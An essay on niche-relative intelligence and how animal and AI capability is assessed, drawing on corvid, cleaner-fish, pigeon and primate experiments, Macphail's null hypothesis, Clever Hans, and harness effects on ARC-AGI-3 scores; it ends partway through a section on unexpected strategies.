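# Niche-relative intelligence and the assessment of general AI capability

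## What it means to say that intelligence is relative to a niche

Niche-relative intelligence is the view that judging how intelligent an animal or machine is requires stating the environment it has adapted to, what brings reward there, and what senses, actions and tools it has. The view grew out of research on animal minds and human decision-making. It matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because people often treat one test score as a sign of general ability.

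Clark's nutcrackers and scrub jays, both members of the crow family, bury seeds and dig them up later, but nutcrackers depend more on their stores. *Performance of Four Seed-Caching Corvid Species in the Radial-Arm Maze Analog* (Kamil, Balda and Olson, 1994) tested four seed-burying species from this family on a room-sized version of the radial maze, a standard test of memory for places. Nutcrackers and pinyon jays learned faster and became more accurate than scrub jays and Mexican jays. But scrub jays beat nutcrackers in *A comparison of four corvid species* (Gould-Beierle, 2000), which used a different radial-maze test where some of the places to remember changed from trial to trial and others stayed fixed. Scrub jays also beat nutcrackers in *The fine-grained spatial abilities of three seed-caching corvids* (Gibson and Kamil, 2005), which tested how well birds judged the distance between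 two landmarks on a computer screen.

According to Balda and Kamil's *Linking Life Zones, Life History Traits, Ecology, and Spatial Cognition*, the more a bird species lives off buried seeds, the better it remembers where it buried them. On that account, the nutcracker specializes in one kind of spatial problem and will not perform at its best on a test that poses another kind. The evidence is only suggestive, because the experiments used different birds and differed in several ways at once, so we can't tell which change reversed the birds' ranking.

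### Niches and tests

In biology, a niche is the environment an organism has evolved to fit. In *Made to Measure* (1999), Bullock and Todd give the example of deep-sea animals, which need high pressure to live and can burst without it. They extend the idea from bodies to ways of making decisions. A method of deciding suits some problems and not others, just as a tin-opener works on most tins but is no use on an oil drum.

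In their main example, a student has job offers from two universities and can ask either of two professors for advice. Across all possible pairs of universities, the first professor is right 80% of the time and the second 70%. The student may still do better with the second. Suppose the pairs the first professor gets wrong make up half of the cases students actually bring, while the pairs the second gets wrong make up only a tenth. Then the first gives good advice 50% of the time and the second 90%. The second can also be the better adviser if the first's mistakes fall on the decisions that matter most.

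A niche, in the sense that matters for intelligence, includes a system's rewards, body and tools as well as its environment. The niche in which someone tests a system can differ from the one to which it has adapted. For example, a nutcracker's memory evolved on mountainsides, but researchers may test it in a laboratory. If the bird scores badly there, it may lack the ability, or the test may suit it poorly.

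AI researchers mostly compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the intended ability, and this can vary with the kind of system being tested. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, points out in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that a test may work reasonably well for people but rest on assumptions that fail for AI. For instance, a machine may have memorised the answers or found a shortcut that no person would use.

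Psychologists also distinguish competence, the ability a system has, from performance, what it shows of that ability on one occasion. A recent AI example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of two-dimensional puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a change to the harness, the software around a model that supplies its inputs, memory and permitted actions. One setting let the model GPT-5.6 Sol retain its earlier reasoning, and the other let it compact a long history. With both enabled, the model's score tripled. It solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. ARC Prize, which organises the benchmark, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% with the standard harness. *Astra's AGI score came from a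 harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's harness.

The natural description, that the model had the competence all along and the standard harness hid some of it, assumes that the competence belongs to the model. Some philosophers would say instead that it belongs to the model and the harness together.

### Main statements of the view

Several lines of thought lead from different starting points to similar conclusions about niche-relative intelligence, though they differ in some respects. No single work founded a theory of it.

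Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, who builds learning machines modelled on infant development, told Manfred Eppe in an interview that intelligences have no natural ordering (*Intelligent behavior depends on the ecological niche*, Eppe and Oudeyer, 2021). Ants cope with extreme climates and chemical conditions that humans handle badly, so by an ant's standards human intelligence is poor. Animals that live where vision is nearly useless need a far more developed intelligence about smells than people have. Oudeyer considers human intelligence an adaptation to a niche too, though an unusual one. It consists largely of other people, and culture constantly changes it. Children have to keep learning new rules and tools because adults keep inventing them.

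A sceptic could reply that the ant's advantage lies in its body, not its intelligence. This objection depends largely on whether body and intelligence can be separated. Oudeyer thinks that, for humans at least, the body is part of both the problem and the solution.

*Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) summarises a talk in which Mirta Galesic of the Santa Fe Institute, starting from the study of decision strategies, proposed treating intelligence as a fit between a cognitive system and its environment. The proposal is modelled on ecological rationality, which concerns how well a strategy suits the environment where someone uses it. One motive was that pigeons did better than people on a version of the Monty Hall problem. In that problem, a player picks one of three doors, a host who knows where the prize is opens another door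 with nothing behind it, and the player may then switch. Switching doubles the chance of winning, yet most people don't switch. Galesic concluded that a human-centred notion of intelligence handles such cases badly, not that pigeons are more intelligent than people.

Under this proposal, researchers would describe a range of strategies, describe environments by features such as predictability, risk and competition, and then measure which strategies succeed in which environments. The proposal still allows for general intelligence, which Galesic suggested might be the ability to examine a problem, represent it well and pick the right tool for it.

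In *Extended Intelligence*, Barack and Jaegle (2022) take the strongest position, that intelligence is a property of an agent together with its context, and never of the agent alone. They define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks, much as fragility is a disposition to break when struck. To find out what has a disposition, they look for the smallest system that would display it. For example, a battery, a wire and a socket, properly connected, will light a bulb that someone screws in. None of the parts would light it alone, so the disposition belongs to the connected system.

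Barack and Jaegle then apply the test to people, borrowing a character named Otto from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Otto has Alzheimer's disease. Manhattan's street grid limits how lost he can get, so he can still reach a museum there, though slowly. With a notebook of directions, he does much better. A man with the same condition who loses his phone in the woods can only wander. They conclude that the navigator is Otto-in-Manhattan, or Otto with his notebook in Manhattan.

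Barack and Jaegle consider the objection that needing something does not make it a part. A plant needs carbon dioxide to make oxygen, but nobody counts the carbon dioxide as part of the plant, so why count the streets as part of what is intelligent? They reply that only surroundings that matter for a particular type of task should be included. The street grid counts because it helps Otto specifically with finding his way, but oxygen does not, because he needs it for everything he does. They admit that this rule will not settle every case. A critic can accept every fact about Otto and still say that the ability is his and the grid merely lets him show it. This disagreement is about what has the ability, and it need not change anyone's prediction of how well Otto will do. Barack and Jaegle call their thesis metaphysical, not a thesis about how to assess intelligence.

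Treating intelligence as relative to a niche affects how individuals can be compared. One thought experiment involves Fred, a master maker of stone axes in the Middle Palaeolithic, and George, who pushes buttons in an automated factory in the year 3000. George makes far better tools with far less effort and would beat Fred on any modern aptitude test, but he would lack the skills that Fred's world demands. Raising both as infants in George's world would not settle which of them is more intelligent either, since Fred owes some of his success to traits, such as a willingness to submit to a long apprenticeship, that might be worth little there.

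### Three readings

"Intelligence is relative to a niche" can mean at least three things.

The weak reading is about measurement. It holds that a score has no definite meaning until someone states the niche in which the system obtained it. The middle reading is that systems can be ranked within a niche, but no single ranking holds across all niches. The strong reading is that general intelligence does not exist.

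Writers on the subject hold different readings. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, clearly hold the middle reading but not the strong one. They reject any single scale, arguing that there are too many goals and environments and no non-arbitrary way to weight them. But they keep the idea of general intelligence, which they understand as breadth. A system is more general the more kinds of goal it can reach and the more kinds of environment it can reach them in. Galesic's proposal also keeps the idea of general intelligence. Oudeyer leans toward the strong reading, saying that human intelligence is "not general at all". Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) defend much the same position at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. Barack and Jaegle say that artificial general intelligence in the strict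 sense is impossible, but allow that a suitably qualified notion of generality could make sense.

None of these readings entails the next, though they are easy to confuse. Suppose system A scores 60 on a task without a notepad and 90 with one, while system B scores 40 and 70. A score of 70 cannot be interpreted without knowing whether a notepad was allowed, because it would beat both systems without one but only equal B with one. The weak reading is therefore true of this task. But the middle reading does not follow, because A ranks above B in both conditions.

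Suppose that A and B each do well on ninety out of a hundred unrelated kinds of problem. A is slightly better on half of them and B on the other half, while a third system, C, is excellent at one kind and hopeless at the rest. No single ranking of the three holds for every kind of problem, yet it would be odd to deny that A and B are more general than C. The middle reading therefore does not entail the strong one. Reversals in ranking also do not rule out a general factor, which is a statistical tendency for scores on different tasks to rise and fall together, because a tendency can have exceptions.

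If two systems swap rank between niches, at least one of their scores has changed. Anyone who accepts the middle reading because of such a swap must therefore accept the weak reading too.

In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) similarly distinguish claims about what intelligence is, how anyone could come to know it, and how to compare systems. They note that a researcher can mix positions. Someone might believe that all intelligence is fundamentally one process and still test each domain separately, because no universal measure is yet workable.

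### What would count against each reading

If the weak reading is right, scores should change when testers change the tools, cues or rewards, and on ARC-AGI-3 they clearly do. A score on one test can also be a poor guide to performance elsewhere. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six AI models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its own capabilities index. Lower-ranked models did not meet the standard either, so the result does not reverse the index's ranking, but it does mean that leading the index doesn't establish that a model can do the job.

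The middle reading is easy to support, because one solid reversal is enough to establish it for a given pair of systems. It is very hard to refute, because someone would have to show the same order in every niche, and *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) points out that nobody can list all environments, let alone test systems in them. Its practical importance depends on how common reversals are among the niches that people care about. If one system stayed ahead under widely varied conditions, including some chosen to favour its rivals, the middle reading would still be true in principle but would matter little for that comparison.

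A strategy that works better than another in one environment can work worse in a different one. Desert ants find their way home by tracking the distance and direction they have travelled, which works well in featureless terrain. Oldenburg and colleagues note that this method would fail badly in a forest full of obstacles, where navigating by landmarks would work better. A believer in one universal intelligence can answer that both methods are approximate solutions to a single problem, planning a path under uncertainty. A pluralist denies that ants and people face the same problem.

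That denial also casts doubt on the other half of the middle reading, which allows ranking within a niche. If a niche includes the body, an ant and a human never share one exactly. Even Otto might be in a different context in the morning than in the evening. Barack and Jaegle reply that some features of a context can vary without making it a new one, just as x can vary along a fitted line while the slope stays fixed. They do not say which features these are, so anyone who ranks two systems has to decide and should state the decision.

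The strong reading depends heavily on what "general" means. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people are good only at the narrow set of tasks that mattered for survival. Magnus Carlsen, the best human chess player, is much weaker than an ordinary chess program. They also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no learning or optimisation method is best on every problem. In December 2025 their co-author Yann LeCun said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general with universal intelligence, as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but held that brains can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues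 answer that real brains never have enough of these, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

They are right about that, but it proves less than they want. If "general" means good at every possible problem, no finite system qualifies and no evidence could count against the strong reading. That reading is worth testing only if "general" means broad, and then human history is the obvious counterevidence. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) cites the spread of humans from the African savannah into deserts, tundra, tropical forests and oceanic islands, and attributes it to general cognitive flexibility. Oudeyer could accept this history but argue that humans spread because they are adapted to cultural change and arrive in new places already carrying other people's inventions. But an adaptation that lets a species keep coping with new kinds of problems looks much like general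 intelligence in the broad sense.

A more direct test would check whether skill transfers when the familiar tools and rewards are removed, and whether scores on unrelated tasks vary together. *Defining Intelligence* describes artificial general intelligence in similar statistical terms, as a reflection of the variance that AI systems' performances share. The strong reading would gain real support if a wide range of tasks showed no transfer and no shared variance. Substantial amounts of both would be strong evidence against it, even if the systems' rankings still changed from niche to niche.

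## How comparative psychologists avoid tests that favour one species

Comparative psychologists, who compare the minds of different species, have tried for more than a century to tell whether a species scores badly because it lacks an ability or because the test doesn't suit it, and they have sometimes got it wrong.

Several measures now suggest that dogs have object permanence, the understanding that a thing still exists when it is out of sight, but dogs did not reliably pass one demanding test of it. In that test, an experimenter puts a reward in a small container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the reward there and then shows the animal that the container is empty. An animal that has followed what happened should search behind the screen. Because dogs did not do this reliably, early researchers concluded that they could not keep track of hidden objects. Voudouris, Cheke and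 Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, point to later research which found that the container distracted the dogs, so they followed it instead of the reward.

Under-attribution means denying an ability that a system has, and over-attribution means crediting it with one it lacks. Voudouris and colleagues warn that correcting for under-attribution can lead to over-attribution. A researcher who keeps adapting a test to suit an animal may end up with one the animal can pass without having the ability. The horse Clever Hans similarly seemed to do arithmetic by picking up his owner's unconscious cues.

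### Contextual variables and systematic variation

The container in the dog test is a contextual variable, a feature of a test that changes the score without changing the ability being tested. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* (Colombo and Scarf, 2020) traces the idea to a 1965 paper by the psychologist M. E. Bitterman, who was trying to explain why fish did not get better at a task in which the rewarded option keeps switching. The fish may have lacked the ability, or they may have done badly because the test was too hard for their senses or movements, because they weren't hungry enough, or because they didn't much like the food.

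*The Comparative Analysis of Learning* (Bitterman, 1975) proposed varying the test conditions within each species to see whether the result changes, a method called control by systematic variation. Bitterman explained that testing every species under the same conditions doesn't work, because nobody knows how to make a rat and a fish equally hungry, or how to tell whether a food pellet is worth as much to a rat as a worm is to a goldfish.

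His example concerns what animals do when rewards stop. Rats that received food on a random half of their training trials typically keep responding longer than rats that received it every time. Among African mouthbreeders, a kind of fish, those that had received food every time kept responding longer. A difference in hunger might explain this, so the experiment included both moderately hungry fish and much hungrier ones. Both groups showed the same pattern, which makes hunger an unlikely explanation. Researchers can test other explanations in the same way, by varying the attractiveness of the food, the effort of the response or the demands on the senses.

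Bitterman thought that researchers would have to consider how the features of a test interact, which can require many experiments. Five features with three settings each make 243 combinations. In practice, researchers can only sample the combinations, and they may miss the one that matters. He therefore held that the claim that a species lacks an ability becomes more plausible as researchers widen the range of conditions in which that species fails to show an effect and another species shows it.

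Rats that keep practising telling two things apart long after they have mastered it sometimes find it easier to reverse what they learned. Most experiments with rats don't find this effect, so its absence in two experiments with fish means little. If intensive research finds an effect in rats and monkeys but not in goldfish and pigeons, it should take fewer experiments to conclude that turtles lack it too. Systematic variation of test conditions is still part of the standard training, and *Research Methods in Comparative Psychology* (Abramson, 2023) teaches students how to use it to choose between explanations.

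A species-fair test keeps the core problem the same for every species and adapts the rest of the procedure, such as the food, the cues and the required movements, to each one.

Colombo and Scarf give an example with pigeons and monkeys. The animal sees a sample, such as a circle, and has to choose the matching picture from two others. Experimenters then switch to new pictures to find out whether it has learned a general rule, "choose the one that is the same". Monkeys could apply the rule to new pictures after training with only two pictures and responding to the sample just once before the choices appeared. Pigeons trained in this way could not, but they succeeded when they trained with three pictures and had to peck the sample twenty times.

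There is a plausible reason for each change. Two pictures make only four displays, and a pigeon can memorise the right answer to each. Three pictures make twelve, which are harder to memorise. Having to peck the sample many times also encourages the bird to treat it as something to be matched rather than as part of a pattern. With both changes in place, the pigeons' results were indistinguishable from the monkeys', even on a version with two new shapes, which both species failed. The shared failure is useful evidence because nobody could have produced it just by adjusting the procedure until the pigeons succeeded.

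### The ephemeral-reward task

Most tests of animal intelligence started with humans or other primates, but the ephemeral-reward task is based on how a fish, the bluestreak cleaner wrasse, feeds. The wrasse eats parasites off other reef fish, its "clients", which come to it at a fixed place on the reef. Resident clients have access to only one cleaner, so they wait their turn. Visiting clients can go elsewhere, and they often leave if the cleaner does not serve them at once. A cleaner is therefore more likely to feed from both clients if it serves the visitor first.

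Salwiczek, Prétôt and colleagues (2012), in *Adult Cleaner Wrasse Outperform Capuchin Monkeys, Chimpanzees and Orang-utans*, recreated this choice with two plates that looked different but held the same amount of the same food. The ephemeral plate stood for the visitor and the permanent plate for the resident. If the animal ate from the permanent plate first, the experimenter withdrew the ephemeral plate and the trial ended after one portion. If it ate from the ephemeral plate first, the permanent plate stayed and the animal could eat both portions.

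This is harder than it sounds because the first portion is the same whichever plate the animal chooses. The advantage of choosing well is a second portion, which comes later and from the other plate. Zentall, Case and colleagues (2018) show in *The Ephemeral Reward Task* why this can mislead an animal. Suppose it starts with the permanent plate on one trial and the ephemeral plate on another. Over the two trials, it eats twice from the permanent plate and once from the ephemeral one. If it credits each portion to the plate that held it, it will come to prefer the permanent plate, which is the wrong choice. Every trial also ends with food from the permanent plate, so the animal is likely to remember that food best.

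Animals passed if they chose the ephemeral plate first in at least nine of ten trials, or slightly less often over two or three sessions. Those that passed generally went on to a reversal, in which the two plates swapped roles.

| Group | Learned within 100 trials | Learned after changes to the procedure | Learned the reversal within 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult cleaner fish | 6 of 6 | not needed | 6 of 6 |
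| Juvenile cleaner fish | 1 of 7 | not tried | 0 of 1 |
| Chimpanzees | 2 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Orang-utans | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 3 |
| Capuchin monkeys | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

The adult fish took 30 to 100 trials, with a median of 45. The one successful juvenile took only 20, but it seems to have preferred the correct plate from the start, since it never changed its preference when the plates swapped roles.

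The trial limit favoured the fish. Salwiczek and colleagues tested the adult fish first and set the limit at 100 trials after seeing that all of them had learned by then, with the slowest needing all 100. A limit chosen to suit capuchins would have changed the results in the table.

In other ways, though, the procedure favoured the primates, because the experimenters adjusted it repeatedly for them and never for the fish. Capuchins got a barrier between the plates and waited five minutes between trials instead of fifteen. Apes would not put up with five minutes, so they waited 90 seconds or less. Salwiczek and colleagues doubt that procedural details explain the fish's lead, and their doubt is reasonable for the details they changed. But the task itself came from the fish's niche, and adjusting the procedure could not change that.

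All the capuchins and three of the orang-utans eventually learned, so failing within 100 trials did not mean they were unable to learn. It is hard to say which change helped, because several things changed at once for the capuchins, and they had also had more practice by then.

The orang-utans' success is harder to interpret because, for them, the experimenters refilled the ephemeral plate after a correct choice, which made that choice more rewarding. Much of the task's difficulty comes from the first rewards being equal, so the change arguably altered the core problem as well as the procedure.

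Once the capuchins had a procedure that suited them and had learned the initial task, seven of the eight learned the reversal in 60 to 90 trials, the same range as the adult fish. The apes did badly, though apes are usually very good at reversals. Salwiczek and colleagues blame frustration, since by the later sessions the apes were hitting or grabbing the trays and often refused to take part.

### Experience, reward and interface

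Salwiczek and colleagues think that adult cleaners learned in the wild to give priority to clients that would otherwise leave, and then applied the same rule to plates. Juveniles rarely deal with such clients, so they have had little chance to learn the rule. The primates had grown up in captivity, where food comes several times a day and rarely gets away. The fish may also have treated the withdrawn plate as a lost partner, which would make a mistake more unpleasant for them. When the plate came back, they touched it the way cleaners touch a client to make up with it.

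*Cue-based decision rules of cleaner fish in a biological market task* (Wismer, Pinto and colleagues, 2019) provides better evidence for the role of experience. It compares cleaners of the same species from two reef sites about three kilometres apart, one with many cleaners and clients and the other with few. From video recordings, it estimates that a cleaner at the crowded site lost about 52 impatient visitors a day, compared with fewer than three at the quiet site. Young cleaners drift in the open sea before settling on a reef, so a purely genetic difference between the sites is unlikely.

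In the laboratory, the colour and pattern of a plate always showed whether it was ephemeral, while its size was only a rough guide. Fish from the crowded site took a median of 40 trials to learn the task, and fish from the quiet site took 105. By the end, the fish from the crowded site chose correctly whatever the plates' sizes, but those from the quiet site did so reliably only when the ephemeral plate was larger. Preferring large clients is a sensible rule in nature, because visitors are usually bigger than residents and bigger fish carry more parasites.

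In this experiment, a fish that chose by size alone would have been correct about 82% of the time. It would have had a good chance of passing, since the pass mark was eight out of ten in two successive sessions. Two fish could therefore pass the same test after learning different things, and the difference would show only in their choices on trials where size did not indicate the correct answer.

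Grey parrots are a problem for the ecological explanation. Zentall and colleagues describe a 2014 study by Pepperberg and Hartsfield in which parrots learned the task fairly easily, although they don't clean fish and naturally feed more like primates. Pepperberg and Hartsfield suggested that how the animal makes its choice mattered. Fish and parrots choose with their mouths and can take only one thing at a time, while a primate has two hands and may tend to reach for both plates.

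Pigeons choose with their beaks, so on this explanation they should find the task easy. But when Zentall and two colleagues tested them, the pigeons failed and came to prefer the permanent plate. They still preferred it after 400 trials in an automated version, so having a single mouth is not enough to solve the task. The parrots had also been trained extensively in other experiments, which may have taught them to choose less hastily, and Zentall and colleagues note that parrots without such training might do worse.

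The pigeons may have preferred the wrong option because they credited each reward to the place where they got it. To test this, the experimenters turned the second option white whenever a pigeon had chosen correctly, so that the extra food would not be credited to the permanent colour. The pigeons then stopped preferring the wrong option, but they chose the two about equally instead of coming to prefer the right one.

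Pigeons learned to prefer the better option when they had to wait 20 seconds between the choice and the first reward. By the end of 400 trials, they were choosing correctly 90% of the time. A comparison group had an equally long wait before the choice and never came to prefer the better option, so the improvement came from the timing of the reward rather than the length of the trial. Rats, which had failed to learn in more than 800 trials of the ordinary task, also learned with the delay.

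Zentall and colleagues offer two explanations for the pigeons' success with the delay. One is that food available at once provokes an impulsive choice, and the delay helps the pigeons hold back by removing the temptation. The other is that animals judge times by their ratio. Without the delay, the first portion comes immediately and the second 1 to 2.5 seconds later, so the birds may easily tell them apart. With it, the portions come after 20 seconds and after 21 to 22.5 seconds. The second wait is then at most about an eighth longer than the first, which may help the birds connect the two portions and treat them as one larger reward.

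Experiments with capuchins fit the first explanation somewhat better. Prétôt, Bshary and Brosnan (2016), in *Factors influencing the different performance of fish and primates*, hid the food from the monkeys without imposing a long delay, and the monkeys improved. They also improved when the food was coloured and the plates were identical, though this may have helped for another reason, since a monkey is likely to look at the food and ignore the plate. Cleaner fish did equally well in every version. Capuchins also learned a computer version of the task, in which the food came from a dispenser away from the choices on the screen.

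No single factor explains all of these results. Experience matters for cleaner fish, the timing of rewards for pigeons and rats, and the cues and the visibility of the food for capuchins. But changing the task did not make the species perform equally well. Pigeons given the delay still took about 70 trials to stop preferring the wrong option. By then, most of the adult cleaner fish would have passed the ordinary task.

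### Macphail's hypothesis

The psychologist Euan Macphail applied the idea of contextual variables very broadly. In *Vertebrate Intelligence* (Macphail, 1985), he argued that experiments had not established any difference in intelligence among non-human vertebrates. He reasoned that whenever one species did better than another, the cause might be perception, motivation or something else unrelated to intellect.

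Macphail considered three explanations for the failure to find differences in intelligence between species. Psychologists might have exaggerated the importance of context and overlooked real differences. Learning mechanisms might be adaptations to particular niches, which would make it meaningless to compare species from different niches. Or there might be no differences to find. Macphail preferred the last explanation, which became known as the null hypothesis. He thought that humans might be superior solely because they have an inborn capacity for acquiring language.

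The ecological view, which is closely related to niche-relative intelligence, holds that learning mechanisms belong to particular niches. Macphail gave two good replies to it in *The comparative psychology of intelligence* (1987). First, whether learning is specific to a niche is an open question, and researchers can answer it only by testing different species in situations that are natural to none of them. Second, some problems occur in every niche. Every niche contains causes and effects, for example, so the ability to detect which events lead to which others would be useful to any animal.

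If Macphail was right, the weak reading of niche-relativity is true of animals, because their scores depend heavily on the conditions of the test. On his view, two species whose ranking reversed from one test to another would still be equally intelligent, and each test would have favoured the species that scored higher on it.

Macphail called a difference between species qualitative if one has a mechanism that the other lacks, and quantitative if both have it but one uses it more efficiently. *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* (Colombo, Scarf and Zentall, 2021) introduces a collection of papers that revisited his hypothesis after more than three decades. Virtually all the contributors agreed with him that there are no qualitative differences, but most rejected his claim that there are no quantitative ones.

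Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, use birds to argue against Macphail. Pinyon jays, which live in flocks of up to five hundred, do better than the less social western scrub-jays at working out that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Macphail could give his usual answer to this result, that the scrub-jays might have cared less about the test. A comparison between crow-family birds that store food and those that do not is harder for him to dismiss. The two groups remembered colours about equally well, but the food-storing birds were better at remembering places. Poor motivation should have lowered the other birds' scores on both tasks. *Arthropod Intelligence?* (Cross and colleagues, 2020) cites a similar contrast, in which primates, unlike pigeons, learn faster when they can sort pictures by attending to a single feature.

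Bastos and Taylor also use evolutionary distance to argue that contextual variables do not cause all the differences in scores. Closely related animals tend to have similar senses and habits, so it should be easier to give them comparable tests. If contextual variables caused all the differences, scores should diverge more between more distantly related species. But great apes, parrots and crows are only distantly related, and all of them pass some difficult tests, such as the one with the moving container, that many of their closer relatives fail.

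This is suggestive but not decisive. A defender of Macphail could answer that distant relatives sometimes share a trait the test requires, such as an interest in handling objects. The container test is also awkward evidence, given what happened with dogs.

### Whether failures can always be excused

The weakness of Macphail's hypothesis is that if context can explain any failure, no experiment could show that one species is less intelligent than another. Bitterman had already raised this worry in 1965, and Macphail accepted that there is "no finite catalogue" of contextual variables. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* (Zentall, 2021) is sympathetic to him but concedes that his hypothesis may be impossible to disprove, because researchers may never be sure that the conditions were right for a given species. The same problem arises when defenders of an AI model blame its every failure on the prompt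 or the harness.

One response is to dismiss far-fetched excuses. Colombo and Scarf say that few people would blame a difference between two species on the size of the pictures used, whereas equipment that prevents an animal from seeing the pictures properly is a fair excuse. This is sensible, but intuition is not a reliable guide, because few people would have guessed that a cleaner fish's success could depend on which of two plates was larger.

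A better response is to require every excuse to make a prediction. If some feature of the test caused the failure, changing that feature should let the animal succeed. The suggestion that having one mouth makes the ephemeral-reward task easier predicted that pigeons would do well, but they did not. The suggestion that immediate food gets in the way predicted that a delay would help, and it did. Salwiczek and colleagues' idea that cleaner fish treat the task as a social one predicts that primates will learn much faster if a human partner replaces the trays.

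Another successful prediction concerns New Caledonian crows. In a test of self-control, an animal finds food in one place, then watches an experimenter move it to another, and has to resist searching the first place. Bastos and Taylor report that the crows did poorly, perhaps because birds are not used to following human hands. After being trained to follow hands, the crows did about as well as great apes.

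This kind of check also applies to AI systems. Language models used to struggle with sums with large numbers, partly because they process text in chunks that may combine several digits. Voudouris and colleagues point out that performance improved greatly when researchers reduced this problem.

There is little reason to blame an animal's failure on the test if no one can say what change to the test would help, or if the change makes no difference. The animal may still have the ability, since an untried change might work. But each change that fails to help is evidence that the animal lacks the ability, especially if it succeeds on other tasks that make the same demands on its senses, movements and motivation.

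An animal can also pass a modified test for the wrong reason. Wismer and colleagues gave cleaner fish a version in which the plates differed only in size. Every juvenile passed when the ephemeral plate was the large one, but three-quarters failed when it was the small one. The fish had preferred large plates from the start, so they could pass the first version by following that preference. A change that restores success is therefore convincing only if the animal still has to solve the original problem. The pigeon experiment met this condition because the delay was the same after a right choice as after a wrong one.

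Researchers can also begin with an easier task that uses the same materials. Bastos and Taylor recommend such baseline tests because an animal that passes one has shown that it can see the objects and make the movements, and that it wants the reward. If it then fails the harder test, a lack of understanding is a more likely explanation. In tests of object permanence, many mammals can follow a reward that moves in plain view but not one that moves inside a container, and Bastos and Taylor conclude that context does not explain the failure. But a baseline can rule out only the difficulties it shares with the main test, so one without a moving container cannot show whether the container distracts the animal.

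Thomas's *Overcoming contextual variables, negative results, and Macphail's null hypothesis*, a commentary on Macphail's 1987 article, describes a neat version of this method. Rats had to choose the odd one out in 300 problems, each presented five times in a row. They did better than chance on the second attempt but never on the first. They could learn the answer to a problem from one attempt, so evidently they could tell the objects apart, could make the response and wanted the reward. But they showed no sign of having learned the general rule, which would have let them succeed on the first attempt.

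Even then, the rats might have needed more examples. Katz, Wright and Bodily, in *Issues in the Comparative Cognition of Abstract-Concept Learning*, describe experiments on whether animals can judge two pictures to be the same or different. They increased the number of training pictures to 128 for monkeys and 1,024 for pigeons, and they count pigeons among the species that can learn the concept. They advise suspending judgement about a species until researchers have tried such variations. They suspect that species differ more in how quickly they learn abstract concepts than in whether they can learn them at all.

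Experiments in which animals fail are also hard to publish. A journal rejected Thomas's study of the rats, and both a reviewer and the editor mentioned its negative results. If researchers mostly publish the experiments in which an animal finally succeeds, Macphail's hypothesis will look better supported than it is.

Colombo and Scarf propose that species can still be compared, because animals differ in intelligence mainly in how carefully researchers have to arrange the conditions before each animal shows what it can do. Monkeys learn the matching rule under many conditions and pigeons only under some, so by this measure monkeys are more flexible. The conditions used to excuse an animal's failure thus become part of the measurement. This is reasonable, since an ability that appears only under special conditions is less useful to the animal. But the amount of adjustment needed depends on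 where the researchers start. Pigeons needed more help than monkeys on the matching task, but on the ephemeral-reward task, which was first used with a fish, capuchins needed a good deal of help and adult cleaner fish needed none.

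## Ruling out other explanations of a good score

A good score can mislead researchers as badly as a poor one, because a system can pass a test without having the ability the test was meant to measure. The best-known case is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that tapped a hoof to answer questions about arithmetic, the time and the composers of musical pieces. People first suspected that his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, was secretly signalling the answers. But Hans could answer when von Osten was absent, and in 1904 an official study concluded that his abilities were genuine.

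The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then ran experiments, most of which compared Hans's performance when the questioner knew the answer with his performance when the questioner did not (Skeptical Inquirer, 2013). Amusing Planet's *Clever Hans* (2020) quotes Pfungst's account of one test. Von Osten whispered a number in the horse's ear, Pfungst whispered another, and Hans had to add the two. Neither man knew the other's number, so only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 answers right.

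Hans also failed when he could not see the questioner's face, as Mitchell notes in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. He stopped tapping when he saw tiny involuntary movements, which he could detect even when Pfungst tried to suppress them.

Sending von Osten away had ruled out only signals from him, because other questioners who knew the answer gave similar signals without realising it. A control can rule out only explanations that someone has thought of, and the early doubters had thought mainly of fraud.

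Psychologists later built equipment that limits contact between animal and experimenter, as *Do Owners Have a Clever Hans Effect on Dogs?* describes. But Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, complained that too many papers still pass peer review without proper controls for cues. He had just reviewed one in which the same person set up each trial, watched the animal choose and recorded the choice. *Effect of horse sleep behavior on performance* (2026) describes a more careful arrangement, in which the experimenter facing the horse did not know in advance when the correct side would change. An animal trainer also watched the experimenters for unintended signals, but only for the first 6 of the 16 horses.

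### Good scores from unexpected strategies

Even without cues from people, an animal may solve a test in a way that nobody expected. *Principles of Animal Cognition for LLM Evaluations* (Rane, Kirkman and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1967 experiment that gave chimpanzees a matching task like the one pigeons and monkeys learned, with a short delay before the choice. The chimpanzees were right more than 90% of the time. Further tests showed that they had learned 17 separate discriminations, each for one particular situation, rather than learning to look for a match. This works as well as a general rule until new pictures appear.

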